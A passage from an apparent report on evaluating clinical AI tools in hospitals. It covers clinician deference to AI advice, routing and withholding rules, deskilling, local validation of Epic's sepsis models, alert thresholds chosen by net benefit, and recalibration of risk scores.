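where *p* is the share of the tool's outputs that are right, *a* is the rise in how often people get the answer right when the tool is right, and *b* is the fall in how often they do when it is wrong. For the radiologists, *p* was 0.9, *a* was 9.7 points and *b* was 6.9 points. The gain was 8.7 − 0.7, or 8 points of ordinary accuracy, which is the difference between 35.5 and 39.5 films out of 50. (Balanced accuracy rose less because it gives the seven films with lesions as much weight as the 43 without.)

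For the people judging moles, written explanations added 2.9 points overall compared with bare predictions. The classifier was right 83% of the time (*p* = 0.83), and the explanations added 4.8 points when it was right (*a*) but took away 6.5 when it was wrong (*b*). If the classifier had been right only half the time and people had reacted in the same way, the explanations would have made them nearly a point worse overall. An explanation that merely increases trust will therefore look like a success in any experiment with a good enough tool. Its results will look worst for the patients the tool usually gets wrong, and errors on those patients are the ones a hospital most needs clinicians to catch.

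This doesn't account for Jabbour's trial, where explanations helped slightly with either model. Senoner and colleagues suggest that seeing biased outputs had lowered the participants' trust, which would explain why explanations of the sound model added only 1.5 points. The tasks also differed, and heatmaps are better suited to finding one small lesion than to choosing between three diseases using laboratory results as well as an X-ray. Even on scans alone, heatmaps don't reliably help. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes 35 neurosurgeons whose accuracy on brain MRIs rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw a model's prediction and to 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap, but the second increase was too small to distinguish from chance.

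Spitzer and colleagues' figures give little support to their view that step-by-step reasoning worked best because it let radiologists judge whether the advice was sound. When the diagnosis and the reasoning were both wrong, radiologists followed the advice in 30.4% of cases, almost the same as the 30.6% for a wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation in the brief format. When the diagnosis was right but the reasoning contained an error, they followed it in 94.0% of cases, slightly more often than when the reasoning was correct, so they can't have been checking the steps very closely. Part of the gain came from the advice itself, because GPT-4 was right on 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and on 15 when it didn't. An advantage remained after Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for this, but it disappeared when they kept only the cases on which all three formats were equally right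 or wrong.

In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue that prose written as deliberation makes a model seem like a superior expert, whatever it computed, and they would discourage people from asking models for reasons. The radiologists' results are less alarming, since written reasons raised their accuracy and didn't change how often they followed wrong advice.

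### Changing how clinicians use the tool

A hospital can change the order in which clinicians see information without knowing anything about the model. Xu and colleagues randomly assigned people to decide before or after seeing the classifier's suggestion, then let everyone decide again. The order made no difference to final accuracy, but it did seem to affect deference. Among physicians who got written explanations, the share who were right only when the classifier was right was 19 points higher if they saw its suggestion first. However, a physician could easily fit this pattern without deferring, because each saw only about two or three wrong suggestions and had little chance of answering correctly unaided.

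Deciding first may also make a tool less useful. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions helped doctors who had not yet formed a hypothesis but did little for those who had. Hatherley and colleagues mention two related measures: delaying the output by thirty seconds and showing several recommendations instead of one. Spitzer's experiment gives reason for caution about the second. When radiologists saw a list of five diagnoses in which the top one and its explanation were both wrong, they still chose it 80% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suspect that a list of five looks complete, so readers stop thinking of anything that isn't on it.

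Recording the clinician's own judgement before showing them the model's output is probably worth the extra seconds, because the hospital then has independent decisions from both on the same patients. Without these, it can't tell whether a clinician copied the model's mistake or would have made it alone.

The pairs can supply a track record to show beside each output. A radiologist looking at a portable film might read that the tool was wrong on 120 of the last 400 such films. Jabbour's participants lacked this kind of information. They could see that the model was focusing on bone, but not how often it was wrong about patients over 80. Senoner and colleagues did not tell their radiologists how accurate the model was on any kind of film, so their results can't show what a track record would have added. The usefulness of a track record depends on which cases are counted as similar. If the hospital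 groups portable films with all the others, the record will make the tool look more reliable on portable films than it is.

The same pairs can be used to give radiologists feedback on their past overrides. In Senoner's experiment, the average radiologist who saw only the model's score overruled about 12 of its 45 right outputs and 3 of its 5 wrong ones. Fewer than one override in five was correct, which most radiologists would presumably want to know. But a single percentage would mislead them. The model missed two of the seven lesions, while the radiologists missed fewer than one on average, so some of their most valuable decisions were overrides. The feedback should separate cases where the radiologist saw a lesion the tool had not flagged from cases where she dismissed one it had flagged.

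Regular counts are also better than waiting for clinicians to learn from memorable cases. Wang and Baiocchi cite evidence that a tool's early mistakes make people sceptical, so they reject good advice later. General training may not be enough, because doctors who had been taught about AI still deferred to a language model's wrong diagnoses in one recent study, according to Bjelogrlic and colleagues.

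### Sending each case to whoever does better

If clinicians can't reliably tell which outputs are wrong, the hospital can decide in advance whose judgement to use for each kind of case. To make a simple routing rule, it needs only a log of past cases that records the clinician's independent decision, the tool's output and the true diagnosis. Suppose a hospital has such a log for 2,000 chest X-rays and sorts it by features that anyone can see before reading the film.

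| Films | Number | Radiologist wrong | Tool wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed machine, no implant | 1,400 | 98 | 42 | 20 |
| Portable machine, no implant | 400 | 40 | 120 | 25 |
| Implant visible, either machine | 200 | 20 | 24 | 8 |
| Total | 2,000 | 158 | 186 | 53 |

The tool is worse than the radiologists overall but much better on ordinary films from the fixed machine. The rule would use the tool's reading for those films and the radiologist's for the other 600, giving 42 + 40 + 20 = 102 errors, 56 fewer than if radiologists decided everything. No rule that chooses between the two readings could make fewer than 53 errors, because both readings are wrong on 53 films.

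The hospital should compare the tool and the radiologist on the films where exactly one of them was wrong, since the other films don't favour either. On portable films the tool alone was wrong 95 times and the radiologist alone 15 times, too large a gap to be chance. On films with implants the counts are 16 and 12, a difference that could easily be chance. The rule leaves those films with the radiologist because there is too little evidence to choose between the two, and the hospital can look again when it has more of them. The hospital also needs to count errors on new films before trusting the figure of 102, because a rule that picks the winner in each group will pick some that won by luck, especially if there are dozens of small groups.

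Counting every error equally can produce a dangerous rule. Senoner's model read 45 of 50 films correctly, and the radiologists who saw its score averaged 35.5, so a rule based on total errors would give every film to the model. The model would then miss two of the seven lesions, compared with an average of 0.7 for the radiologists, though it would raise only 3 false alarms compared with their 14. If a missed lesion is worse than about eight false alarms, the radiologists should keep the films. The hospital has to decide how many false alarms a missed lesion is equivalent to, because the log doesn't contain that number.

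Much of the gain from the rule will disappear if radiologists are allowed to overrule the tool on the 1,400 ordinary films and do so as freely as those in Senoner's experiment.

### Withholding uncertain outputs

Another rule is to hide the tool's output when its confidence is low and leave the clinician to decide alone. Suppose a tool makes 100 errors on 1,000 films, and the hospital withholds the 300 outputs with the lowest confidence. Radiologists read those 300 films unaided and get 45 wrong. If 79 of the tool's errors were among the 300, 21 remain on the other films, and the total falls from 100 to 66. If the tool's confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, only about 30 of its errors will be among the 300. About 70 then remain, and adding the radiologists' 45 raises the total to about 115.

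So the hospital has to check that low confidence goes with more errors, which it can do using logged outputs and outcomes. Some language models would fail this check. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) asked three models to rate their confidence in their leading diagnosis from one to five. On 318 cases, each model's average rating was between 4.1 and 4.2, and the averages hardly differed between cases that a panel of dermatologists had found easy and cases it had found hard. Withholding the diagnoses with low ratings would therefore not have picked out the hard cases.

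Instead of the model's stated confidence, a hospital could use the lack of a supportive citation as a sign that an answer from CORA may be wrong. In Chanda's experiment, three physicians rated the citations for each of 192 questions. CORA was right on 143 of the 154 questions where most of the physicians found a supportive citation, and on 25 of the other 38. Withholding those 38 answers would remove 13 of CORA's 24 errors, but also 25 correct answers.

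Physicians almost always resisted wrong answers that lacked a supportive citation, so the withholding rule would mostly hide errors that did little harm. It would still show the 11 errors that had convincing citations, which misled physicians most often. A hospital should therefore judge a withholding rule by the final decisions of clinicians who work under it, because the tool's accuracy on the outputs it still shows can improve while those decisions stay the same.

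### When clinicians lose practice

All these rules depend on clinicians continuing to read as well unaided as they do now, which they may not. Bjelogrlic and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in which endoscopists, who examine the bowel with a camera, detected less without AI after using it routinely.

Wang and Baiocchi define four effects that separate this loss from a tool's benefit. Suppose that doctors who have never used a tool detect 30% of cases of some condition. They detect 38% on their first day with it and 36% after a year. If the hospital then switches it off, they detect 25%.

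- The immediate effect is the change on first use, 38 − 30 = +8 points.
- The habituation effect is the change that comes with repeated use, 36 − 38 = −2 points.
- The global effect compares constant use with no use at all, 36 − 30 = +6 points, and is the sum of the previous two.
- The skilling effect compares doctors who have just lost the tool with doctors who never had it, 25 − 30 = −5 points.

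A common trial design, which switches the tool on and off at random from patient to patient, would overstate the tool's benefit because the same doctors treat both groups. Once those doctors are out of practice, they detect 36% with the tool and 25% without it, so the trial would report a benefit of 11 points. The true benefit is 6 points, and the other 5 come from the decline in unaided detection that the tool caused. Wang and Baiocchi propose giving some doctors the tool throughout and others never, while the rest start or stop using it at staggered times. They reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, more than half of them medical, and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over time.

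A routing rule could cause the same loss, because radiologists would stop reading the ordinary films that it gives to the tool. The hospital would also stop collecting the paired decisions that justified the rule. It could send some of those films, chosen at random, to a radiologist who reads them before seeing the tool's output. If she read one in twenty of the 1,400 films, her usual error rate of 7% would give about 5 errors on 70 films, and a rise to 10% would give 7, a difference nobody would notice. If she read one in five, the same rise would take her from about 20 errors to 28, enough to prompt a closer look but not enough to be sure that her reading had worsened.

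## Testing the tool on local patients and setting the alert threshold

A hospital needs to know how well a tool does on its own patients before anyone acts on the tool's outputs. The maker's figures are a poor substitute, as hospitals learned from Epic's sepsis score. Epic released the first version in 2018 and reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 at three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined outside researchers' tests of that version at 11 sites, covering more than 900,000 hospital stays, and found a pooled AUROC of 0.65.

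A local test involves five decisions, best made in this order: what counts as the outcome, how to run the tool without influencing care, whether to count patients or single predictions, how to treat warnings that come after doctors already suspect the condition, and where to set the alert threshold. Depending on the first four, the same tool can look excellent or useless.

### Fixing the outcome definition

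No single test establishes that a patient has sepsis, so the hospital needs a rule that a computer can apply to its records to determine who had sepsis and when it began. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified cases for version 1 from billing codes and dated their onset from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. But hospitals bill differently, and clinicians miss some cases. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) used a definition closer to those of the federal health agencies and left out scores that came too late. Epic's model had an AUROC of 0.63 on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that the two groups defined sepsis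 and its onset differently.

The definition of sepsis matters even when the tool and the patients stay the same. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) compared scores from the second version of Epic's sepsis model with three standard definitions, using 198,494 hospital visits at Mass General Brigham.

| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUROC |
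|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

The tool's AUROC is highest under the SEP-1 definition of sepsis, but a larger share of its alerts are correct under Sepsis-3. At the thresholds that best balanced sensitivity and specificity, about 11% of flagged patients had sepsis under Sepsis-3 and 7% under SEP-1, which classifies fewer than half as many patients as septic. A hospital that chose its definition after seeing these results could pick the one that gave the figure it preferred.

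The onset time matters most if the alert is meant to speed up treatment. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read summaries of eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of seven hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. Dutta and colleagues' median warning came 3.4 hours before that point, which would have been more than three hours late by those clinicians' standard.

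### Running a silent trial

In a silent trial, the tool scores live patients while the hospital hides the scores from the clinicians treating them. Unlike a test on old records, the trial includes the delays and gaps in live data. Hiding the scores also prevents them from changing the outcomes. Otherwise, a false alert that prompts a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics may count as correct, because those orders are part of the Sepsis-3 definition. Wong and colleagues' 2026 study of four health systems had this weakness because the hospitals depended on sepsis alerts and couldn't switch them off. The recorded rate of sepsis didn't change significantly when the hospitals moved to the new version, which is somewhat reassuring.

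A silent trial can also reveal faults unrelated to the patients. Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, tested a neural network that reads ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys and predicts which will need surgery. Its AUROC was 0.90 on a random fifth of the original images but 0.50 in the silent trial, where it flagged every kidney. The new patients were younger and had a different mix of left and right kidneys, so the team added age and side to the model, but this raised the AUROC only to 0.51. They then noticed that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUROC to 0.84, and the team didn't have to work out what the network had been responding to. Specificity was still only 26% at their chosen threshold. After they retrained the network with the silent-trial images added, specificity reached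 52% in a second silent trial.

The trial has to last long enough to include enough patients with the condition. If 4% of admissions develop sepsis, 1,000 admissions will include about 40 cases, and a measured sensitivity of 60% could easily be wrong by 15 percentage points. With 10,000 admissions, the margin is about 5 points. Sepsis is much rarer among children in emergency departments. TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases* describes a test on 166,943 visits in New York, only 189 of which involved sepsis. Epic's children's model caught 36% of those cases. The article reports a negative predictive value of 99%, meaning that 99% of the children the model didn't flag were free of sepsis. A tool that never gave an alert would have done at least as well on this measure, because 99.9% of all the children were free of sepsis.

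The count should also include septic patients the tool never scored. Epic's second version gives no reliable score in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who met the sepsis definition within that hour without a blood count. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all septic patients. The 10,000-admission example uses Michigan's rates, so its 400 septic patients would be only 70% of the total, and about 170 more would be uncounted. The tool's 240 correct alerts would then cover 42% of septic patients instead of 60%. However, an alert might have added little for the uncounted patients, since their doctors probably suspected sepsis on arrival.

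*Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, notes that silent trials vary widely and that no formal guidance for them exists. A hospital therefore has to decide for itself how long to run the trial and how to handle missing scores. It can also use the trial to choose the tool's settings, as one hospital trust did with a tool that reads chest X-rays in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*.

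### Counting patients or predictions

The median patient at Michigan had 93 scores with Epic's second version. To count by patient, the hospital takes each person's highest score before sepsis or discharge and checks whether it passed the threshold. To count by prediction, it checks for each score during the stay whether sepsis followed within a fixed period, such as eight hours.

In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran the second version of the sepsis model silently, without local tuning, during 31,951 stays at three hospitals around Boston. They then measured its performance both by patient and by prediction. The AUROC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one, when they counted by patient, but 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one, when they counted by prediction.

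Tuttle and colleagues argue that the count by patient is also biased. For septic patients, it used only the highest score in the eight hours before onset, so it left out a premature alert two days earlier, even though a nurse would have had to respond to it. Patients without sepsis had little time to set off a false alert because their median stay was less than five hours, compared with nearly seven days for septic patients.

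Results counted by prediction also depend on the method chosen. Wong and colleagues got AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 with a 12-hour window, well above 0.62. Their hospitals had tuned the model, but the method probably contributed to the difference too. Tuttle and colleagues compared patients at the same hour of their stays and averaged the results. High scores and sepsis are both concentrated in the first hours, so this method leaves out the model's ability to rank a new arrival above a patient on the third day.

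The length of the time window can change the result several-fold. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 7,183 emergency visits in Houston during which version 1 of the model gave an alert. Sepsis followed within six hours of the alert in 7.6% of these visits, but occurred at some point in the stay in 31.4%. In half of the visits with sepsis, the alert came after it had begun.

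Whether to count by patient or by alert depends on what staff will do with the alert. If they put the patient on a watchlist for the rest of the stay, counting by patient is reasonable, and Wong and colleagues' hospitals would have had to watch four to eight patients for each case. If a nurse has to come immediately because sepsis is likely within 12 hours, counting by alert is better, and those hospitals had 21 to 35 alerts for each case.

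### Warnings that come after the doctor's own suspicion

An alert that arrives after the doctor has ordered antibiotics may be correct, but it adds little to what she already knows. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much of version 1's apparent accuracy came from such alerts. They used 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan and took an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that clinicians suspected sepsis.

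| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the sepsis definition | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before that point and before any sign of suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The performance in the last row is no better than chance. That row matters most for early warning because, in 85% of septic stays, clinicians had placed one of these orders before the patient met the definition of sepsis.

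Version 1 used antibiotics as one of its predictors. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders antibiotics, the order raises the score, and the patient later meets the definition of sepsis. The model then appears to have predicted the illness, although its score partly reflects the doctor's own judgement. If the doctor hasn't noticed a patient's sepsis, no order raises the score, so the model does worst where a warning would be most useful. Jenna Wiens, who worked on the study, suspects that other data in the record also reflect clinicians' suspicions, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

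Predicting early is also harder for any model because the record contains less information. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no clinicians' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 when they removed the later scores, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. So more than half of Epic's drop might have happened even if its model had not relied on antibiotic orders.

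An alert that comes late by this standard might still speed up a treatment that someone is considering. Epic (2021) pointed to an independent study in which its sepsis warnings led to faster antibiotics and better outcomes. Kamran and colleagues cite another study that found no improvement in time to antibiotics.

### What changed in the second version

Epic released version 2 in 2022. It adds together the results of many small decision trees and allows local tuning. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that it also adopted the Sepsis-3 definition on the advice of doctors from several health systems.

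Wong and colleagues tested the tuned model on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. Its patient-level AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and was still 0.80 to 0.90 when they used only scores from before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, lactate or cultures. Dutta and colleagues also found that version 2 still performed well when they dropped the scores that followed orders for cultures or antibiotics. However, dropping the scores that followed the first lactate order lowered the Sepsis-3 figure from 0.89 to 0.75. Version 2 may still depend partly on clinicians' suspicion, although the restriction may also have changed which patients were compared.

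The improvement is real but smaller than a comparison with the pooled 0.65 suggests, because version 1 scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients in the same four systems. Tuning can't account for all of the improvement, since the untuned model reached 0.86 when Tuttle and colleagues counted by patient.

Outside testing exposed the weakness of version 1, but Epic's success in replacing it doesn't prove that people can repair a model they don't understand. Version 1 was a simple regression. Epic kept it secret, but its own staff could read the weights, and they eventually built a different model instead of correcting it. The kidney network is better evidence because no one could read its reasoning from its weights, yet changing the file format restored most of its ranking ability.

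Results also differ widely between hospitals. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals. It was lower where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses. Patel and colleagues found variation in Epic's other tools too.

| What the tool predicts | AUROC reported by Epic | Pooled AUROC in outside tests |
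|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Death, for planning end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

Although the scores in the first row match closely, they ranged from 0.72 to 0.85 among seven hospitals in one health system, Yale New Haven. The gap in the third row is partly due to which patients were tested. The end-of-life tool scored 0.82 among people 65 or older, but 0.71 and 0.73 in two groups with cancer, where so many patients are gravely ill that ranking them is harder. Epic replied in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* that most of the tests involved first-generation models, and that it too advises customers to validate locally.

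### Choosing the threshold with net benefit

A hospital can't safely copy another hospital's threshold. The four systems Wong and colleagues studied needed thresholds of 14, 29, 35 and 37 on the same 100-point scale to catch 60% of septic patients. At those thresholds, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

Net benefit puts detected cases and false alerts on one scale:

net benefit = TP/*n* − (FP/*n*) × *p*/(1 − *p*)

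Here TP is the number of flagged patients who have the condition, FP the number of flagged patients who don't, and *n* the total number of patients. *Decision curve analysis* defines *p*, the threshold probability, as the lowest risk at which a doctor or patient would choose to intervene. This choice reflects a judgement about harm. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* explains that someone who would treat at a 5% risk considers an untreated case 19 times worse than an unnecessary treatment. The threshold probability differs from the alert threshold on Epic's scale, where a score of 60 doesn't mean a 60% risk unless the hospital recalibrates the scores.

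In the 10,000-admission example, the alert found 240 septic patients and flagged 1,632 patients without sepsis. If *p* is 10%, then *p*/(1 − *p*) is 1/9, so nine false alerts cancel one correct alert. The net benefit is 0.0240 − 0.0181 = 0.0059, which is equivalent to finding about 59 septic patients per 10,000 admissions with no false alerts.

*Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* adds that a tool is worth using only if it beats both intervening for everyone and intervening for no one. The next table compares these options and includes the lower alert threshold considered earlier, which would find 300 septic patients and flag 2,880 others. The table's figures are net true positives per 10,000 admissions, and flagging no one always gives zero.

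| *p* | Current threshold | Lower threshold | Flag everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 190 | 211 | 103 |
| 5% | 154 | 148 | −105 |
| 10% | 59 | −20 | −667 |
| 15% | −48 | −208 | −1,294 |

The current threshold is worthwhile only if *p* is below 13%, the alert's positive predictive value. The lower threshold adds about 21 false alerts for each extra case it finds, so it is the better choice only if *p* is below about 4.6%. A *p* that low might be reasonable if an alert only prompts a nurse to look at the patient. If the alert leads straight to strong antibiotics, *p* should be higher.

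Net benefit counts every correct alert as a gain, even when the doctor is already giving antibiotics. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, version 1 flagged 6,971 hospitalized patients. Of these, 843 had sepsis, and only 183 of the patients with sepsis had not received timely antibiotics. If the same proportion held in the example, about 52 of the 240 correct alerts would be useful, and the net benefit at *p* = 10% would be −129. Version 2 may well do better, but a hospital should repeat the calculation using only the alerts that come before its clinicians act.

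### Staff time and repeated alerts

A threshold with a positive net benefit can still create more work than the staff can do. If the 10,000 admissions arrive over a year, the tool flags about five patients a day at the current threshold and nearly nine at the lower one. At 20 minutes per assessment, a nurse would need about an hour and 40 minutes a day at the current threshold and almost three hours at the lower one.

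False alerts per day are easier to plan around than specificity. In *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis*, an emergency department's alert caught 76.4% of cases and gave a median of 9.6 false alerts a day. A slightly lower threshold would have caught 79.0% and given 11.2. Statistical rules that balance sensitivity and specificity don't account for this workload. Dutta and colleagues applied such a rule to patients admitted through the emergency department and got a threshold of 18, which would have flagged 36% of them.

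A hospital with few staff can set a high threshold and make sure someone responds to every alert. RWJBarnabas Health, a group of 11 hospitals in New Jersey, sent alerts from Epic's deterioration tool to rapid response teams only when patients reached the highest-risk threshold. Mortality among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas Health AI system cuts patient deaths by 18%*, and teams were called out in 37.5% of these patients' stays, up from 25.3%. Other changes over the same period may have contributed to the fall in deaths. The tool ranks patients by risk only moderately well in most hospitals, so the extra team visits may have mattered as much as the score's accuracy.

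Many hospitals also silence repeat alerts, because a patient whose score stays high would otherwise set off a new one every 15 minutes. Wong and colleagues simulated a rule that blocks further alerts for eight hours after the first. The rule greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones were still false.

Silencing can also block an alert that a patient needs. Suppose a patient's score passes the threshold at 8 a.m., a nurse finds nothing wrong, and the patient starts to deteriorate at noon. Under the eight-hour rule, no new alert can appear until 4 p.m. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated such a rule, the AUROC counted by prediction fell from 0.62 to 0.53, probably because early false alerts were common among patients who later developed sepsis. A hospital could instead allow a second alert if the score has risen by, say, ten points since the first. It can use the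 scores logged in the silent trial to count the alerts under each rule and the septic patients each would miss.

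## Recalibrating the risk scores

Many tools show clinicians the score itself as a percentage. Unlike moving the alert threshold, recalibration can make that percentage more accurate, and a silent trial supplies the scores and outcomes it needs.

### Drawing and reading a calibration curve

Suppose a tool gives each of 10,000 admissions one of four predicted risks, and 400 of the patients develop sepsis. The last two columns of the table show the risks after two possible corrections.

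| Predicted risk | Admissions | Sepsis cases | Observed risk | Intercept corrected | Intercept and slope corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5,500 | 106 | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| 5% | 3,100 | 114 | 4% | 3% | 4% |
| 20% | 1,200 | 123 | 10% | 13% | 10% |
| 60% | 200 | 57 | 29% | 46% | 29% |

A calibration curve plots predicted risk on the horizontal axis and observed risk on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated tool would follow the diagonal. This tool's curve starts on the diagonal at 2% and falls further below it as predicted risk rises, so the tool is about right for low-risk patients but predicts twice the observed risk for the sickest. Real scores take many more values, so statisticians either group patients with similar scores or fit a smooth curve to all of them. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) repeat a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without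 it in *Calibration*. If 4% of admissions develop sepsis, finding 200 patients with it takes 5,000 admissions.

A hospital with fewer cases can estimate two numbers instead of a whole curve. Both use the log-odds, or logit, of *p*, which is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). The calibration intercept is the amount to add to every patient's log-odds so that the predicted number of cases equals the observed number. Its target is 0, and a negative value means the tool overestimates risk. In the example, the tool predicts 625 cases and 400 occur, which gives an intercept of about −0.55.

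The hospital gets the calibration slope by fitting a logistic regression that predicts the outcome from the tool's log-odds alone. The slope is the number by which the regression multiplies those log-odds, and ideally it is 1. A slope below 1, such as the 0.7 here, means that the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low, and a slope above 1 means they are too moderate. The same regression also produces an intercept, −1.2, which differs from the other intercept, −0.55, because it is added after the log-odds are multiplied by 0.7. Published studies don't always make clear which of the two intercepts they report.

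A hospital can't guess these numbers from how common the disease is. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model of coronary artery disease built on patients of whom 31% had the disease. The model overestimated risk in Innsbruck, with an intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63, even though 44% of patients there had the disease, which might suggest it would underestimate their risk. The hospital also can't count on getting the numbers from the model's developers. *Risk of bias and applicability of prediction models* reports that the publications on seven models gave no intercept or slope for any of them. The reviewers wrote to all seven research teams and five replied, but none could supply the numbers.

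### Four ways to correct the scores

The smallest correction changes only the intercept. As *Validation and Recalibration of Two Multivariable Prognostic Models for Survival and Independence* explains, the analyst keeps the model's original log-odds fixed and fits a single number to add to them. In the sepsis example, this corrects the total number of predicted cases, but it still gives the sickest group a risk of 46% instead of 29% and worsens the prediction for the largest group.

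Logistic recalibration corrects the slope as well:

*p*′ = expit(*a* + *b* × logit(*p*))

Here *p* is the tool's risk, *p*′ is the corrected risk, and expit converts log-odds back into a probability. With *a* = −1.2 and *b* = 0.7, a predicted risk of 20% has log-odds of −1.39. Multiplying by 0.7 gives −0.97, subtracting 1.2 gives −2.17, and expit turns that into 10%. The same steps turn 5% into about 4% and 60% into about 29%. A score of exactly 0% or 100% has no finite log-odds, so the analyst has to move it slightly first.

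Machine-learning researchers call this correction Platt scaling, although some apply the formula to the probability instead of its log-odds. The difference can matter because setting *a* to 0 and *b* to 1 leaves good scores unchanged on the log-odds scale, but no setting does so when the formula uses raw probabilities.

Isotonic regression doesn't assume any formula. It starts with the observed risk at each score and pools neighboring scores wherever the higher score has the lower observed risk. For example, if 12 of 100 patients with a score of 30% have the event and only 8 of 100 with a score of 35% do, both groups get a corrected risk of 10%. The corrected risk therefore rises in steps and never falls as the score increases. This method can fit a curve that Platt scaling can't, but it can also fit chance variation.

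Recent studies disagree about whether Platt scaling or isotonic regression works better. *Prediction of vancomycin-resistant phenotype in ICU-onset sterile-site Enterococcus-positive cultures* tested three models whose predictions were too moderate, with calibration slopes of 1.41, 2.41 and 1.46. Platt scaling brought the slopes to 0.94, 1.02 and 1.01, while isotonic regression overcorrected two of them to 0.48 and 0.41. *The crucial role of machine learning models in predicting current childhood asthma* used 1,638 patients to fit the corrections and found that isotonic regression improved calibration, while Platt scaling often worsened it. One of the asthma models was already almost perfectly calibrated, with a slope of 0.97, so any correction risked doing harm. Platt scaling is probably the safer default for a hospital with few cases, but the hospital should check either correction on patients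 it didn't use for fitting.

Refitting estimates a new weight for every predictor. *External validation of models for predicting cumulative live birth* compares the options for a model that predicts success in fertility treatment. Logistic recalibration multiplied every weight by about 0.75. Refitting changed the weights individually, and the weight for injecting a single sperm into the egg fell from 0.216 to almost zero. Recalibration can't change weights individually because it adjusts only the final score. A hospital without the model's formula can refit only by persuading the maker to do it or by building a new model from the same inputs.

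### Choosing the smallest sufficient correction

More elaborate corrections always fit past patients at least as well, so a hospital needs some protection against choosing one that merely fits noise. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* describes a closed testing procedure, which compares simpler options with a full refit:

1. If refitting isn't significantly better than the original model, keep the original.
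2. Otherwise, if refitting isn't significantly better than changing the intercept, change only the intercept.
3. Otherwise, if refitting isn't significantly better than logistic recalibration, use logistic recalibration. If it is, refit.

Each comparison uses a likelihood ratio test to check whether the larger update raises the probability of the observed outcomes by more than its extra fitted numbers would by chance. *Update and, internal and temporal-validation of the FRANCE-2 and ACC-TAVI early-mortality prediction* applied the procedure to two models that predict death after heart-valve replacement.

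A hospital that can't refit can still use the test to choose between the two simplest corrections. In the sepsis example, the test statistic for adding the slope is about 62, well above the 3.8 needed for significance at the usual 5% level. With a tenth of the patients and 40 cases of sepsis, it would be about 6, which is still significant. With 20 cases it would be about 3, and the hospital would correct only the intercept even though the true slope was 0.7. A non-significant result may therefore mean only that there were too few cases.

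There is no agreed minimum number of events for each correction. In the example, the slope is uncertain by about ±0.07 with 400 cases and ±0.23 with 40. A few dozen cases are therefore enough for a rough intercept, but a hospital would want at least 100 to 200 before relying on the slope. Isotonic regression estimates a whole curve, so it makes sense to require at least the 200 events and 200 non-events suggested for drawing one. An old rule of thumb for refitting is at least ten events per weight, or 300 for a model with 30 predictors, and flexible models need more.

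More extensive updates may not justify the extra data they need. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that updating a model repeatedly was better than leaving it alone, but that refitting and closed testing never outperformed simple recalibration and often needed substantially more patients.

### What happens to the ranking and the alerts

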